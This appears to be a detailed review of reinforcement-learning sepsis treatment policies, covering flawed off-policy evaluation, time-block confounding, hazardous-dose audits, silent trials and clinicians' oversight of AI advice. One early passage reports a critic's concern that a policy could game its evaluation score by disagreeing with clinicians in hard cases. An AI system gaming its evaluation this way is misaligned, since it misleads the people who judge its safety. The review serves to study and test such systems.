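Jeter and colleagues also argued that the estimator counts the deaths of very sick patients against clinicians but drops those patients from the policy's score whenever the policy would have treated them differently. Komorowski and colleagues answered that it drops such patients regardless of who was right, so the omission need not favour the policy. This is true in general, but the omission does favour a policy that disagrees with clinicians mainly in cases that end badly. Jeter and colleagues also suggested that the program could learn to protect its score by disagreeing with clinicians in hard cases. The 2018 program could not have learned this directly, because it was trained on the table of movements between states, and the team used importance sampling only to compare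 finished policies. However, the team could still have selected such a policy by picking the highest scorer out of 500.

The most alarming evidence was a chart of one patient whose mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries, stayed below the recommended 65 mm Hg for hours while the program advised no treatment. The program was a version of the AI Clinician built by Jeter and colleagues, who had requested the original code in October 2018 and still didn't have it several months later. Their version used one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. Komorowski and colleagues objected that a different model, trained on a sicker group, was weak evidence about theirs, and that one chosen patient proved nothing. They also thought the case odd because the human clinicians had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours. These objections are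 valid. The chart shows that this type of training can produce such advice, but not how often the original would give it.

In their defence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, almost a third, clinicians had therefore chosen it 5% of the time or less. They also used their table of movements to simulate patients under the clinicians' own policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This shows that the table can reproduce the care it was built from, but it doesn't test the table's predictions for treatments that clinicians seldom gave.

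Komorowski and colleagues, who designed the program, had the better argument about its reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the program to be rewarded for reaching short-term goals such as a normal blood pressure, because it might otherwise learn strange behaviour. Komorowski and colleagues cited randomised trials in which different blood-pressure targets made no difference to mortality, and evidence that improving such numbers can worsen survival. They accepted that the program's four-hour time steps were coarse.

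They also called the system a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" as a medical device, and said it might have learned some incorrect decisions. Three of them, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had joined Gottesman in writing guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare that appeared in January 2019.

Gottesman and colleagues also point out that if the problem is defined with fluid and vasopressors as the only actions, the model treats every other therapy as outside anyone's control. If the doctors who start vasopressors early also give antibiotics early, the program would credit the vasopressors with lives that the antibiotics saved.

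### Why clinicians stopped or withheld treatment

A vasopressor dose may fall because the patient is recovering, or because the family and doctors have agreed to stop life-sustaining treatment. The dosing data look alike in both cases. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) calls this the palliative confounder. It cites studies in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. A program that imitates such data can learn to reduce support as a patient deteriorates.

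Ren and Liao ran a counterfactual audit of two models, MedDT and HCT-RL, changing one input to see how the recommended dose responded. They raised lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen and normally calls for more resuscitation. MedDT lowered its vasopressor dose as lactate rose, while HCT-RL responded in the medically expected direction. The audit doesn't require an estimate of survival, so it avoids the weaknesses of importance sampling, but it can catch only errors that someone thought to look for.

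The AI Clinician's designers had foreseen the problem and excluded patients who had received vasopressors, had them stopped by the end of the data and died within 24 hours. This rule misses patients whose doctors decided earlier not to escalate treatment. It may also make stopping vasopressors look safer than it was, because it removes patients who died after a vasopressor was stopped and keeps those who survived.

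### Whether dosing leaves a visible trace

Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, asked whether records of this kind contain enough information to learn from. They trained 81 models on hourly data from 33,779 patients to predict how three severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. If differences in dosing matter, models given the doses should predict better than models without them, but they hardly did. Replacing the real doses with zeros, or with doses shuffled between patients, changed the typical error by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

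Doctors gave different doses to patients in similar condition. When the team trained models to predict the doses, the predictions were poor, especially for fluid. Uniform treatment therefore doesn't explain why the doses added little to what the patient's state already showed. The variation in dose had little visible effect on severity, perhaps because a wide range of doses works about equally well.

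This counts against any claim that better dosing would prevent most deaths, but it doesn't rule out a smaller, worthwhile benefit. A treatment that saved two more patients in a hundred would barely change the average error of a severity forecast. Confounding by severity could also hide a real effect. The team adds that their models may not have used the doses well.

### Four hazardous scenarios

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), including some of the AI Clinician's designers, tested the program's safety with a method borrowed from safety engineering. They asked experts to define four situations in which a dose would be plainly hazardous, then counted how often clinicians and the program chose such a dose in 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, a rough guide to how full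 the circulation is.

| Patient's condition (pressures in mm Hg) | Hazardous decision | Data points with the condition | Hazardous decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
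| Arterial pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions in all (a decision can fall under two headings), or 2.2% of the data points. The original policy made 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. The retrained policy made 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

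The exercise showed that the original policy would repeat most of these hazards at nearly the clinicians' rate, which the value estimates had not revealed. The penalty helped only modestly. Since blood pressure, fluid balance and dose completely define each scenario, a few fixed rules could block all 18,929 remaining cases. A hospital would presumably want such rules whatever policy it installed.

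Festor and colleagues did not study what happened to the patients, so it is less certain whether the decisions were harmful. Clinicians tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients with a brain haemorrhage need their blood pressure kept high, and the exclusions had probably missed some dying patients. A program that always treated low blood pressure would score perfectly but might treat some people who were better off without treatment.

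The estimated values, 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the safer one and 0 for clinicians, are harder to accept. If survival scores +100 and death −100, as in the 2018 paper, a value of 0 means that half the patients died and 99.5 means that one in 400 did. (The 2018 discount can't have applied, because it would limit a survivor's score to 99 in any course longer than one step.) Recorded 90-day mortality in the 2018 MIMIC cohort was 18.9%, which would give clinicians a value of about 62. So the clinicians' figure seems far too low, and the original policy's is higher than changing fluid and vasopressor doses could plausibly achieve. Over 2,000 resamplings of the data, the middle half of the original policy's estimates were all 99.5, as expected if nearly every patient with substantial weight in the estimate had survived.

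The drop from 99.5 to 90 also does not measure any loss in survival from the added safety. Festor and colleagues note that the second figure includes the new penalties, so some fall was certain. Measuring a loss in survival would require scoring both policies on survival alone.

### When time blocks reverse cause and effect

Averaging a patient's readings over a block of time can hide the condition that prompted a treatment. Suppose a patient's arterial pressure is 72 at 8:00 and 50 at 9:00. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:10, and the pressure is 74 at 10:00 and 76 at 11:00. A four-hour block averages these readings to 68 and records a vasopressor dose beside them. The record then shows a patient with an acceptable pressure who received the drug, and a program trained on it may learn to give the drug to similar patients. The average also includes readings taken after the dose, which won't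 be available at the bedside when the program has to recommend a treatment. Jeter and colleagues described this error in 2019. The AI Clinician was open to it because it averaged measurements over the same four hours as the doses.

The usual remedy is to pair each dose with the readings from the block before. If blood pressure averaged 78 in that earlier block, the vasopressor appears to be a response to a pressure of 78, and the pressure appears to fall to 68 afterwards. The drug then seems to have caused the drop that prompted it.

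Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how common this reversal is in patients on insulin infusions, where a glucose reading often prompts a change of dose. When a paired reading and dose change fell in the same block, grouping reversed their apparent order over 70% of the time, and longer blocks made reversal more common. They then trained three algorithms on data from simulated diabetes patients, either grouped or left at their natural times, and tested the resulting policies on the simulated patients. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician who generated the data, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the ungrouped data.

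When run on the grouped data, fitted Q evaluation missed the damage and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. Its estimates were reasonably accurate on the ungrouped data. A tester who uses the same distorted blocks as the trainer will tend to confirm the trainer's mistakes.

The size of the effect in sepsis is unknown because the simulation differed from real care. Its decisions came at random times, whereas doctors act sooner when a patient is deteriorating. It also had fewer variables than real patient records from which a program might recover the information that averaging hid. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had regrouped their data into time intervals. They recommend keeping the original times and using a form of reinforcement learning that allows for unequal gaps between decisions.

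Shorter time blocks partly address this problem. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* compared several lengths and found the best overall performance and stability at one and two hours. However, that comparison relied on past records, and one-hour blocks require four times as many decisions per patient as four-hour blocks, which can leave fewer patients whose treatment matches the policy throughout.

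### When to start vasopressin

The OVISS study narrowed the problem to when to start a second drug, vasopressin. Guidelines suggest adding it if blood pressure stays low on norepinephrine, but don't specify when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that decides each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. They used 3,608 patients from five California hospitals for development, held back 628 for an internal check, and tested the policy on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

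Under the rule, 87% of the outside patients would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who actually did. They would also have started it at a lower norepinephrine dose (a median of 0.20 against 0.37 µg/kg/min) and slightly sooner, four hours after the onset of shock instead of five. Importance sampling favoured the rule. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care agreed with the rule. Applied to the outside patients' overall mortality of 41%, that would mean a fall to about 36%. This benefit is large but conceivable, unlike the one estimated for the AI Clinician.

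It was sensitive to choices that have little to do with medicine.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death when care agreed with the rule | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Pittsburgh hospitals, with hospital and unit features added | 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| Two-hour steps | Not statistically significant | |
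| Equal weights for the parts of the reward | Not statistically significant | |

The Bottom Line's *OVISS* (2025), an appraisal for intensive-care clinicians by Hrishee Vaidya, who later co-wrote the study of time blocks, describes how the program was rewarded. The program earned 1 point for each hour a patient survived and lost 20 for a death, with smaller bonuses for improvements in blood pressure, lactate, norepinephrine dose and organ function. Without the bonuses, a patient who dies after 44 hours earns it 24 points, as many as one who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours. Vaidya objects that the training method could choose actions never seen in a given state without being penalized.

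Confounding could account for the whole result. The team calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain it if linked by a ratio of 1.46 to both agreement with the rule and death. The data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors drained or removed it, and either might plausibly have an effect that strong. Two checks for false associations found no statistically significant ones, but their intervals were too wide to rule out a modest one. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule also had less than half the odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function. According to Vaidya's summary, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had shown no significant survival benefit and little improvement in kidney problems, so such a large difference may mean that patients treated according to the rule were less ill to begin with.

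Validating the OVISS result in more hospitals protects against a rule that merely fits the habits of California, but not against a bias that all the hospitals share. Doctors in Boston and Pittsburgh probably also hold back or go ahead with treatment for reasons they don't record. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use would need randomised trials first.

### Which failures need new data

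More careful work on existing records could have exposed a good many of these problems, and in several cases it did.

| Failure | What existing records can show | What they can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| A few survivors dominate the estimate | The effective sample size, and a conversion of the value into a death rate | More patients treated as the policy recommends |
| Time blocks reverse cause and effect | The true order, from the original times | The order of events that staff entered late |
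| The result depends on the reward or step length | Whether it survives other reasonable choices | Which result is right |
| Plainly hazardous doses | How often the policy recommends them | Whether clinicians' exceptions were deliberate |
| Withdrawal of care looks like recovery | Some cases, from clinicians' notes | The goal of treatment at each decision, where nobody wrote it down |
| Unrecorded reasons for treatment | How strong such a reason would have to be | The reason itself |
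| Treatments that clinicians rarely gave | That the evidence is missing | The effect of giving them |

The first four mostly need better analysis, and a hospital could reasonably require those checks before it gives a system access to live data. A larger database of the same kind would not help much with the last three. Developers would have to record what clinicians know and intend when they make each decision, or assign treatment at random so that a doctor's unrecorded reasons don't affect which drug the patient gets.

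Sepsis researchers have mostly tested policies on past records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, from November 2026, has a language model propose eight candidate treatments and a separate scoring step choose among them, but its main test uses MIMIC-III and the grid of 25 dose combinations. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies from across healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 relied on past records alone, two used simulators and three evaluated a policy in a prospective human trial. One of those three concerned insulin, and none was among the sepsis studies they cite. As of late 2026, no randomised trial results appear to have been published for a sepsis dosing policy learned in this way, though a review of published papers would miss a trial still under way.

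## Running a system silently beside real care

In *silent mode*, also called shadow mode, a system runs on current patients, but the staff treating them can't see its output. This is the first stage at which the system has to work with whatever data the hospital has when a decision is made. Silent mode suits predictors better than treatment policies, because clinicians can't act on a recommended dose they don't see, so its effect on the patient isn't tested.

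### What happens in a silent run

1. The hospital connects the program to its live record system, which passes on measurements as staff and machines enter them.
2. The program computes its output as often as it would in real use, for example every 15 minutes for a sepsis alert.
3. Software stores each output with the time and the inputs behind it, while clinicians treat patients as usual.
4. Researchers wait until the outcomes are known and compare them with the stored outputs.

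| What the run tests | What researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | How many of the required measurements are present at each decision, and how late the rest arrive |
| Software failures | Outages, freezes and slow responses |
| Changed patient mix | How current patients differ from those in the training data |
| Alert volume | How many alerts staff would receive each day, and how many would be false |
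| Thresholds | Cases caught and false alarms at each possible cut-off score |
| Subgroup performance | Accuracy by sex, age, ethnicity or equipment |

Past records can hide timing problems because they are usually complete by the time researchers receive them. The AI Clinician's training data, for example, gave the program laboratory results too early. This can't happen with a live feed, which has no result to send until the laboratory releases one.

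Several of these measures can change together. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reported that the daily number of alerts from a widely used sepsis predictor rose by 43% when the pandemic reached those hospitals, even though they had cancelled elective surgery and had fewer patients. EHRIntelligence reported that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and that Michigan's own hospital paused the alerts after nurses complained. A silent run before the pandemic could not have predicted this, because it would have tested the system only on patients who arrived during the run.

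### A kidney model that failed in Toronto

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in Toronto of a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine drains poorly. Many cases resolve on their own, but some infants have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually repeat ultrasounds every three to six months for several years, and some infants also need scans that involve radiation and a catheter. The model used an early ultrasound to estimate whether the kidney was obstructed, so that some infants might avoid these tests and others might have surgery sooner.

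The main score was the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The team had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 infants and held back a random fifth for testing. On the test set, the model scored 0.90 and correctly identified 92% of obstructed kidneys (*sensitivity*) and 69% of unobstructed ones (*specificity*).

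From August to December 2020, the team ran the model silently on 523 scans from new patients. Its AUROC fell to 0.50. It classed every scan as showing an obstructed kidney, including all 387 scans of unobstructed kidneys, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero. Checking only for missed cases would not have revealed the problem.

Kwong and colleagues found three differences between the old and new data. In the new data, the infants were younger (35 weeks on average instead of 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% instead of 36%), and the images were PNG files instead of JPEGs. Adding age and side to the model's inputs helped only slightly, but re-saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the lost performance.

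| Test | AUROC, images only | AUROC, with age and side added |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back fifth of the original data | 0.90 | |
| First silent trial, before the format was corrected | 0.50 | Slightly higher |
| First silent trial, images re-saved as JPEG | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The file format therefore explains nearly all of the drop. Unlike PNG, JPEG compression discards fine detail, so the model may have come to depend on patterns that compression leaves in an image. The original test could not reveal this because a random split gave the training and test sets the same kind of file. The team retrained the model on both datasets and ran a second silent trial on new patients. The second trial is better evidence that the repair worked, because the first was no longer an independent test once the team had used it to find the fault.

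The final model's sensitivity was above 90% in every subgroup by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal code. Its specificity varied much more but stayed above 50%. The team also surveyed families, and 68% of the 44 respondents supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor.

Hiding the output also kept the predictions from affecting the outcome used to measure the model's accuracy. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if the infant eventually had surgery. Surgeons who had seen the predictions might have operated on more of the infants the model flagged, which would have made the model look more accurate than it was. Even in a silent trial, surgery is an imperfect measure of obstruction, because it depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's preferences.

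### The Epic sepsis model and the case for local testing

Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis predictor in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). About one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. Of the septic patients it flagged, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics.

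In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he disagreed with its definition of sepsis.

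A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients showed how much the timing of predictions matters. The sepsis tool's AUROC was 0.87 when researchers counted predictions from every stage of the hospital stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). HealthITAnalytics reported that it was 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. A silent run can reveal this drop because it records the time of every score, but only if researchers exclude the scores that came too late to help.

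In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. To compare the systems, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

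| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in every health system, but no single threshold would suit them all. If Michigan adopted Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Alert volume also remained high, and staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

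The last column of the table reflects a missing-data problem. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share caught at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

Staff could see the second version's alerts during this study, which could have inflated its measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician took a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help create the case it predicted. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. As of August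 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

Differences of this kind are the main argument for testing a system in each hospital that plans to use it. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group preparing guidance on silent trials. The paper argues that local evidence of performance, fairness and safety is the evidence most often missing. A silent trial can supply it, and can also help a hospital choose thresholds, check data security and see whether the output would arrive in time to be useful. The paper also lists workflow testing as a benefit, but a silent run can test only part of the workflow because nobody responds to the output.

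In mivision's *Global Guidelines Needed For Safer AI Use In Medicine*, McCradden hopes that silent trials will become mandatory. The obstacle is that a hospital needs enough suitable patients, AI expertise, data storage and a senior clinician who can secure funding, according to Kwong and colleagues. A universal requirement would probably be hardest on small hospitals, which may also differ most from the places where developers train their models.

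### What published silent trials leave out

Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, searched for silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Of the 891 articles they identified, 75 met their definition. This is a small number for a decade of medical AI, and Berkhout and colleagues similarly found only a handful in intensive care.

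The trials used different names for the method, used it for different reasons and reported different things, so they are hard to compare. Nearly all gave technical scores such as the AUROC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians at that hospital established about the patient, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. This is a serious omission because a score can depend heavily on how a case is defined, as the Epic model shows. The trials also gave relatively little attention to how people would use the system, or to consulting patients and staff.

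No formal guidelines for silent trials existed when the review appeared. Tikhomirov told mivision that some trials had used measures with no clinical value, while others had reported the bare minimum. A hospital therefore learns little from hearing that a system has "passed a silent trial" unless it also asks what the trial measured.

### The AI Clinician's live studies

The AI Clinician's designers at Imperial College London planned two live studies of their sepsis policy. The first, XP1, received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022 and was to run in silent mode at two National Health Service trusts in London, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. The doctors on duty would not see the policy's recommendations, and off-duty intensive-care doctors would review batches of patient data with the names removed.

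According to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2022), the team would record how often the required data were available, how long the program took to respond and how often it froze. Each reviewing doctor would write down a dose of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing the program's dose, then rate the program's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The study excluded patients who were not to receive full treatment, which reduces the risk of confusing withdrawal of care with recovery.

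XP1 planned to include only 15 patients, which is enough to find frequent technical faults but not rare ones. A fault that appeared in none of the 15 could still affect up to about 18% of patients (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The case for the study rested partly on weak evidence. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* repeats the observation that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the program's, a pattern that can appear even with a random policy. It also gives the team's estimate that the program could achieve a 10% relative reduction in mortality, which is far more believable than the 2018 value estimates.

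The second study, XP2, was to run the program in real time on bedside computers. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists three intensive care units at Imperial's trust and one at University College London Hospitals, with 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. The program would no longer run silently, because doctors would see its suggested dose, according to the record reproduced by Syfrah (2023). They would answer whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to deliver it.

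Neither study appears to have published results as of December 2026. XP2 was due to finish in June 2023 and XP1 in August 2024. The XP2 record, dated February 2023, describes XP1's testing in the past tense, yet the XP1 record still showed one hospital recruiting and the other waiting to start that October. The team may have been delayed, or may have finished but not yet published, so the lack of results is not evidence that the program failed. Without results, though, the best-known sepsis policy still has no public record of how it performs on live data. The team has published related work, including a pilot study of doctors' acceptance by Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*.

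### After the first disagreement

Even complete results from XP1 could not have shown whether patients would do better on the program's doses. When a hospital hides a recommended dose, the patient gets the clinician's dose, so from the first time the two differ, the log records how the patient does under the clinician's treatment, not the policy's. Kwong and colleagues did not have this problem because they hid predictions about whether a kidney would need surgery, which they could check against what happened.

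In this invented example, a patient in septic shock has already had one litre of fluid, and the clinician and the policy each make a decision every four hours.

| Time | Patient's condition | Clinician's treatment | Policy's logged advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Arterial pressure 58, one litre of fluid so far | One more litre of fluid | Start a vasopressor, no fluid |
| 12:00 | Pressure 62, two litres so far | Start a vasopressor, no fluid | Start a vasopressor, no fluid |
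| 16:00 | Pressure 68, two litres so far, needs more oxygen | Same vasopressor dose, no fluid | Same vasopressor dose, no fluid |

At 08:00 the policy's recommendation differs from the clinicians' decision. The patient gets the litre of fluid, which results in the pressure of 62 at noon. The log doesn't show what would have happened if the hospital had followed the policy. The patient would have reached noon with one litre of fluid and four hours of vasopressor. The pressure might have been 70, and the policy might then have recommended a lower dose. Or the vasopressor might have raised the pressure while the organs still got too little blood, and the policy would have had to detect this and recommend fluid.

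The two later agreements don't fill the gap, because they concern a patient who has already received two litres of fluid. Under the policy, the patient would not have been in that condition at noon. By 16:00 the patient also needs more oxygen, possibly because of the extra fluid, so the policy's third recommendation addresses a problem that its first choice might have avoided, though that choice might also have caused a worse one. Combining the three logged recommendations doesn't reconstruct the policy's course of treatment either, since the program computed the second and third after the clinician had changed the patient's condition.

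In a silent trial, measuring an earlier outcome doesn't show how well a treatment policy would work, because that outcome, such as blood pressure an hour later, still results from the clinician's treatment. *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests that a silent trial can track an early outcome that correlates with the one that matters, but this works for a predictor, not a policy.

Other patients can help, because clinicians will have given some of them the treatment the policy would have chosen. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026), which presents a sepsis policy, proposes a silent protocol along these lines. Researchers would log the advice, the clinicians' actions and the outcomes, then analyse agreement and safety events and estimate the policy's value. That estimate is again off-policy evaluation. The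 records are newer and come from the hospital where the policy would be used, but clinicians still choose treatments for reasons they may not record. Patients whose whole course of treatment matches the policy's advice are also as scarce as in older records.

Researchers can always calculate how often a policy agrees with doctors, but a high rate doesn't show that the policy is good. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (2023) reports that a steroid policy's agreement with doctors in past records rose from 22% to 63% during training. With five options, chance alone would give about the starting rate, so the program learned something about how doctors prescribe. A program trained only to copy them would probably have agreed more often.

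For a single decision, a policy's benefit is the share of patients for whom it disagrees with clinicians, multiplied by the average difference in outcome between the two choices in those patients. A silent run measures only the share. Suppose a policy disagrees with clinicians about 200 of 1,000 patients. Following it could prevent ten deaths among those 200 or cause ten more, and the log would show 80% agreement either way. A policy that always agreed with clinicians would have no benefit, because following it would change nothing.

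*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* proposes a more demanding version of the agreement test (ARDS is a severe form of lung failure). About 350 clinicians from six US hospitals would read nine patient histories and try to tell an AI system's treatment plans from those of real clinicians. Under the protocol, consistent failure to tell them apart would count as a strong early sign of safety. The test should catch bizarre advice before any patient receives it. But a system with the same bad habits as clinicians would also pass, perhaps including the untreated low blood pressure that Festor and colleagues counted.

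Disagreements between the policy and the clinician are more useful if researchers examine them one at a time. They can check whether the policy misread the patient, used a stale measurement or recommended a clearly dangerous dose. They can also ask the treating clinician, after the decision and without revealing the policy's advice, why the patient got that treatment. The clinician may answer that the patient was too frail for more fluid, or that the family had asked the doctors not to escalate treatment. Past records often lack these reasons, but during a silent run the hospital can record them while someone still remembers them.

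## How clinicians use and correct a system's advice

Once clinicians can see a program's advice, patients' treatment depends on both the advice and how clinicians respond to it, so a test has to measure more than the program's own error rate. Doctors may ignore a good program, which leaves patients with little benefit, or catch a poor program's mistakes before they do much harm.

### The harm rate of a joint policy

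If clinicians simply accept or reject each recommendation, the rate of harmful treatment is roughly

H = u × a + (1 − u) × r × h

Here u is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, and a is the chance that a clinician accepts an unsafe one. The second term is the harm from rejecting safe advice, where r is the chance that a clinician rejects a safe recommendation and h is the chance that the treatment they choose instead is harmful.

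Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are unsafe. Clinicians accept 20% of the unsafe ones, which harms 10 patients. They also reject 30% of the 950 safe ones, or 285, and 4% of their replacements are harmful, which adds about 11. The total is 21 per 1,000. (The formula leaves out patients whose clinician rejects unsafe advice and then makes a different harmful choice, about two more here.)

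Delivering the same advice automatically would have harmed 50 patients. Clinicians working alone would have harmed 40, if 4% of all their decisions are harmful. The combination is safer than either alone, even though the program is worse than the clinicians. But this result assumes that the program and the clinicians make mistakes on different patients. If both make mistakes on the same difficult patients, clinicians will accept more of the unsafe advice and most of the advantage will disappear.

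General scepticism doesn't solve the problem, because it lowers a and raises r together. Clinicians who rejected everything would be back at 40.

### Dangerous doses on a simulated ward

For sepsis dosing, estimates of a and r come from a simulated ward at Imperial College London. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 38 intensive-care physicians each reviewed six patients, for 228 trials. The room had a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the bedside nurse. Physicians chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour, saw a recommendation and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to deliver it.

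The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, so the results describe the physicians' behavior rather than a real program's. Each physician received six recommendations, two of them unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts physicians who let the dose through but asked for a senior opinion. That seems generous, since the senior colleague would also have had to spot the problem. The percentages imply that physicians failed to stop 13 of the 76 unsafe doses and asked for a senior opinion on seven of those 13 (54%). Physicians asked about as often after unsafe advice in general (57%), so those who missed the danger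 were no more likely than the others to seek help.

Several features of the experiment probably made the physicians look more reliable than they would be on a ward. A third of the advice was unsafe, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the physicians were not under time pressure. They also knew that no one had tested the system prospectively, and the researchers asked them for every patient whether they would stop the dose. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe may have inflated the stopping rate.

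An objection is also less likely to be necessary when unsafe advice is rare. In this study, about 63 of the 107 recommendations that physicians stopped were unsafe. If only 1% of advice were unsafe and physicians behaved in the same way, they would stop about 295 of every 1,000 recommendations, and only eight of those would be unsafe. A hospital that reviewed these objections would find almost all of them unnecessary and would probably press staff to object less.

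A physician could refuse a dangerous dose and still prescribe more than before because of the advice. Physicians changed their own prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the advice. As a fraction of the gap between their first dose and the recommended one, they moved about as far towards unsafe advice as towards safe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for senior help, which would offer some protection in a hospital with a senior doctor available.

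The "nurse" then made up to three scripted attempts to change each physician's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two physicians, both junior, agreed to allow a dose they had stopped.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed eye-tracking data from the half of the physicians whose data were usable. The screen showed four explanations beside each recommendation, including the patient data that had supposedly influenced it most and a forecast of short-term mortality. Physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, against 704 when it was safe), but they looked hardly any more at the explanations. With 19 physicians, the study was too small to rule out a modest difference in attention to the explanations. Physicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness were also unrelated to how much they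 had looked at it.

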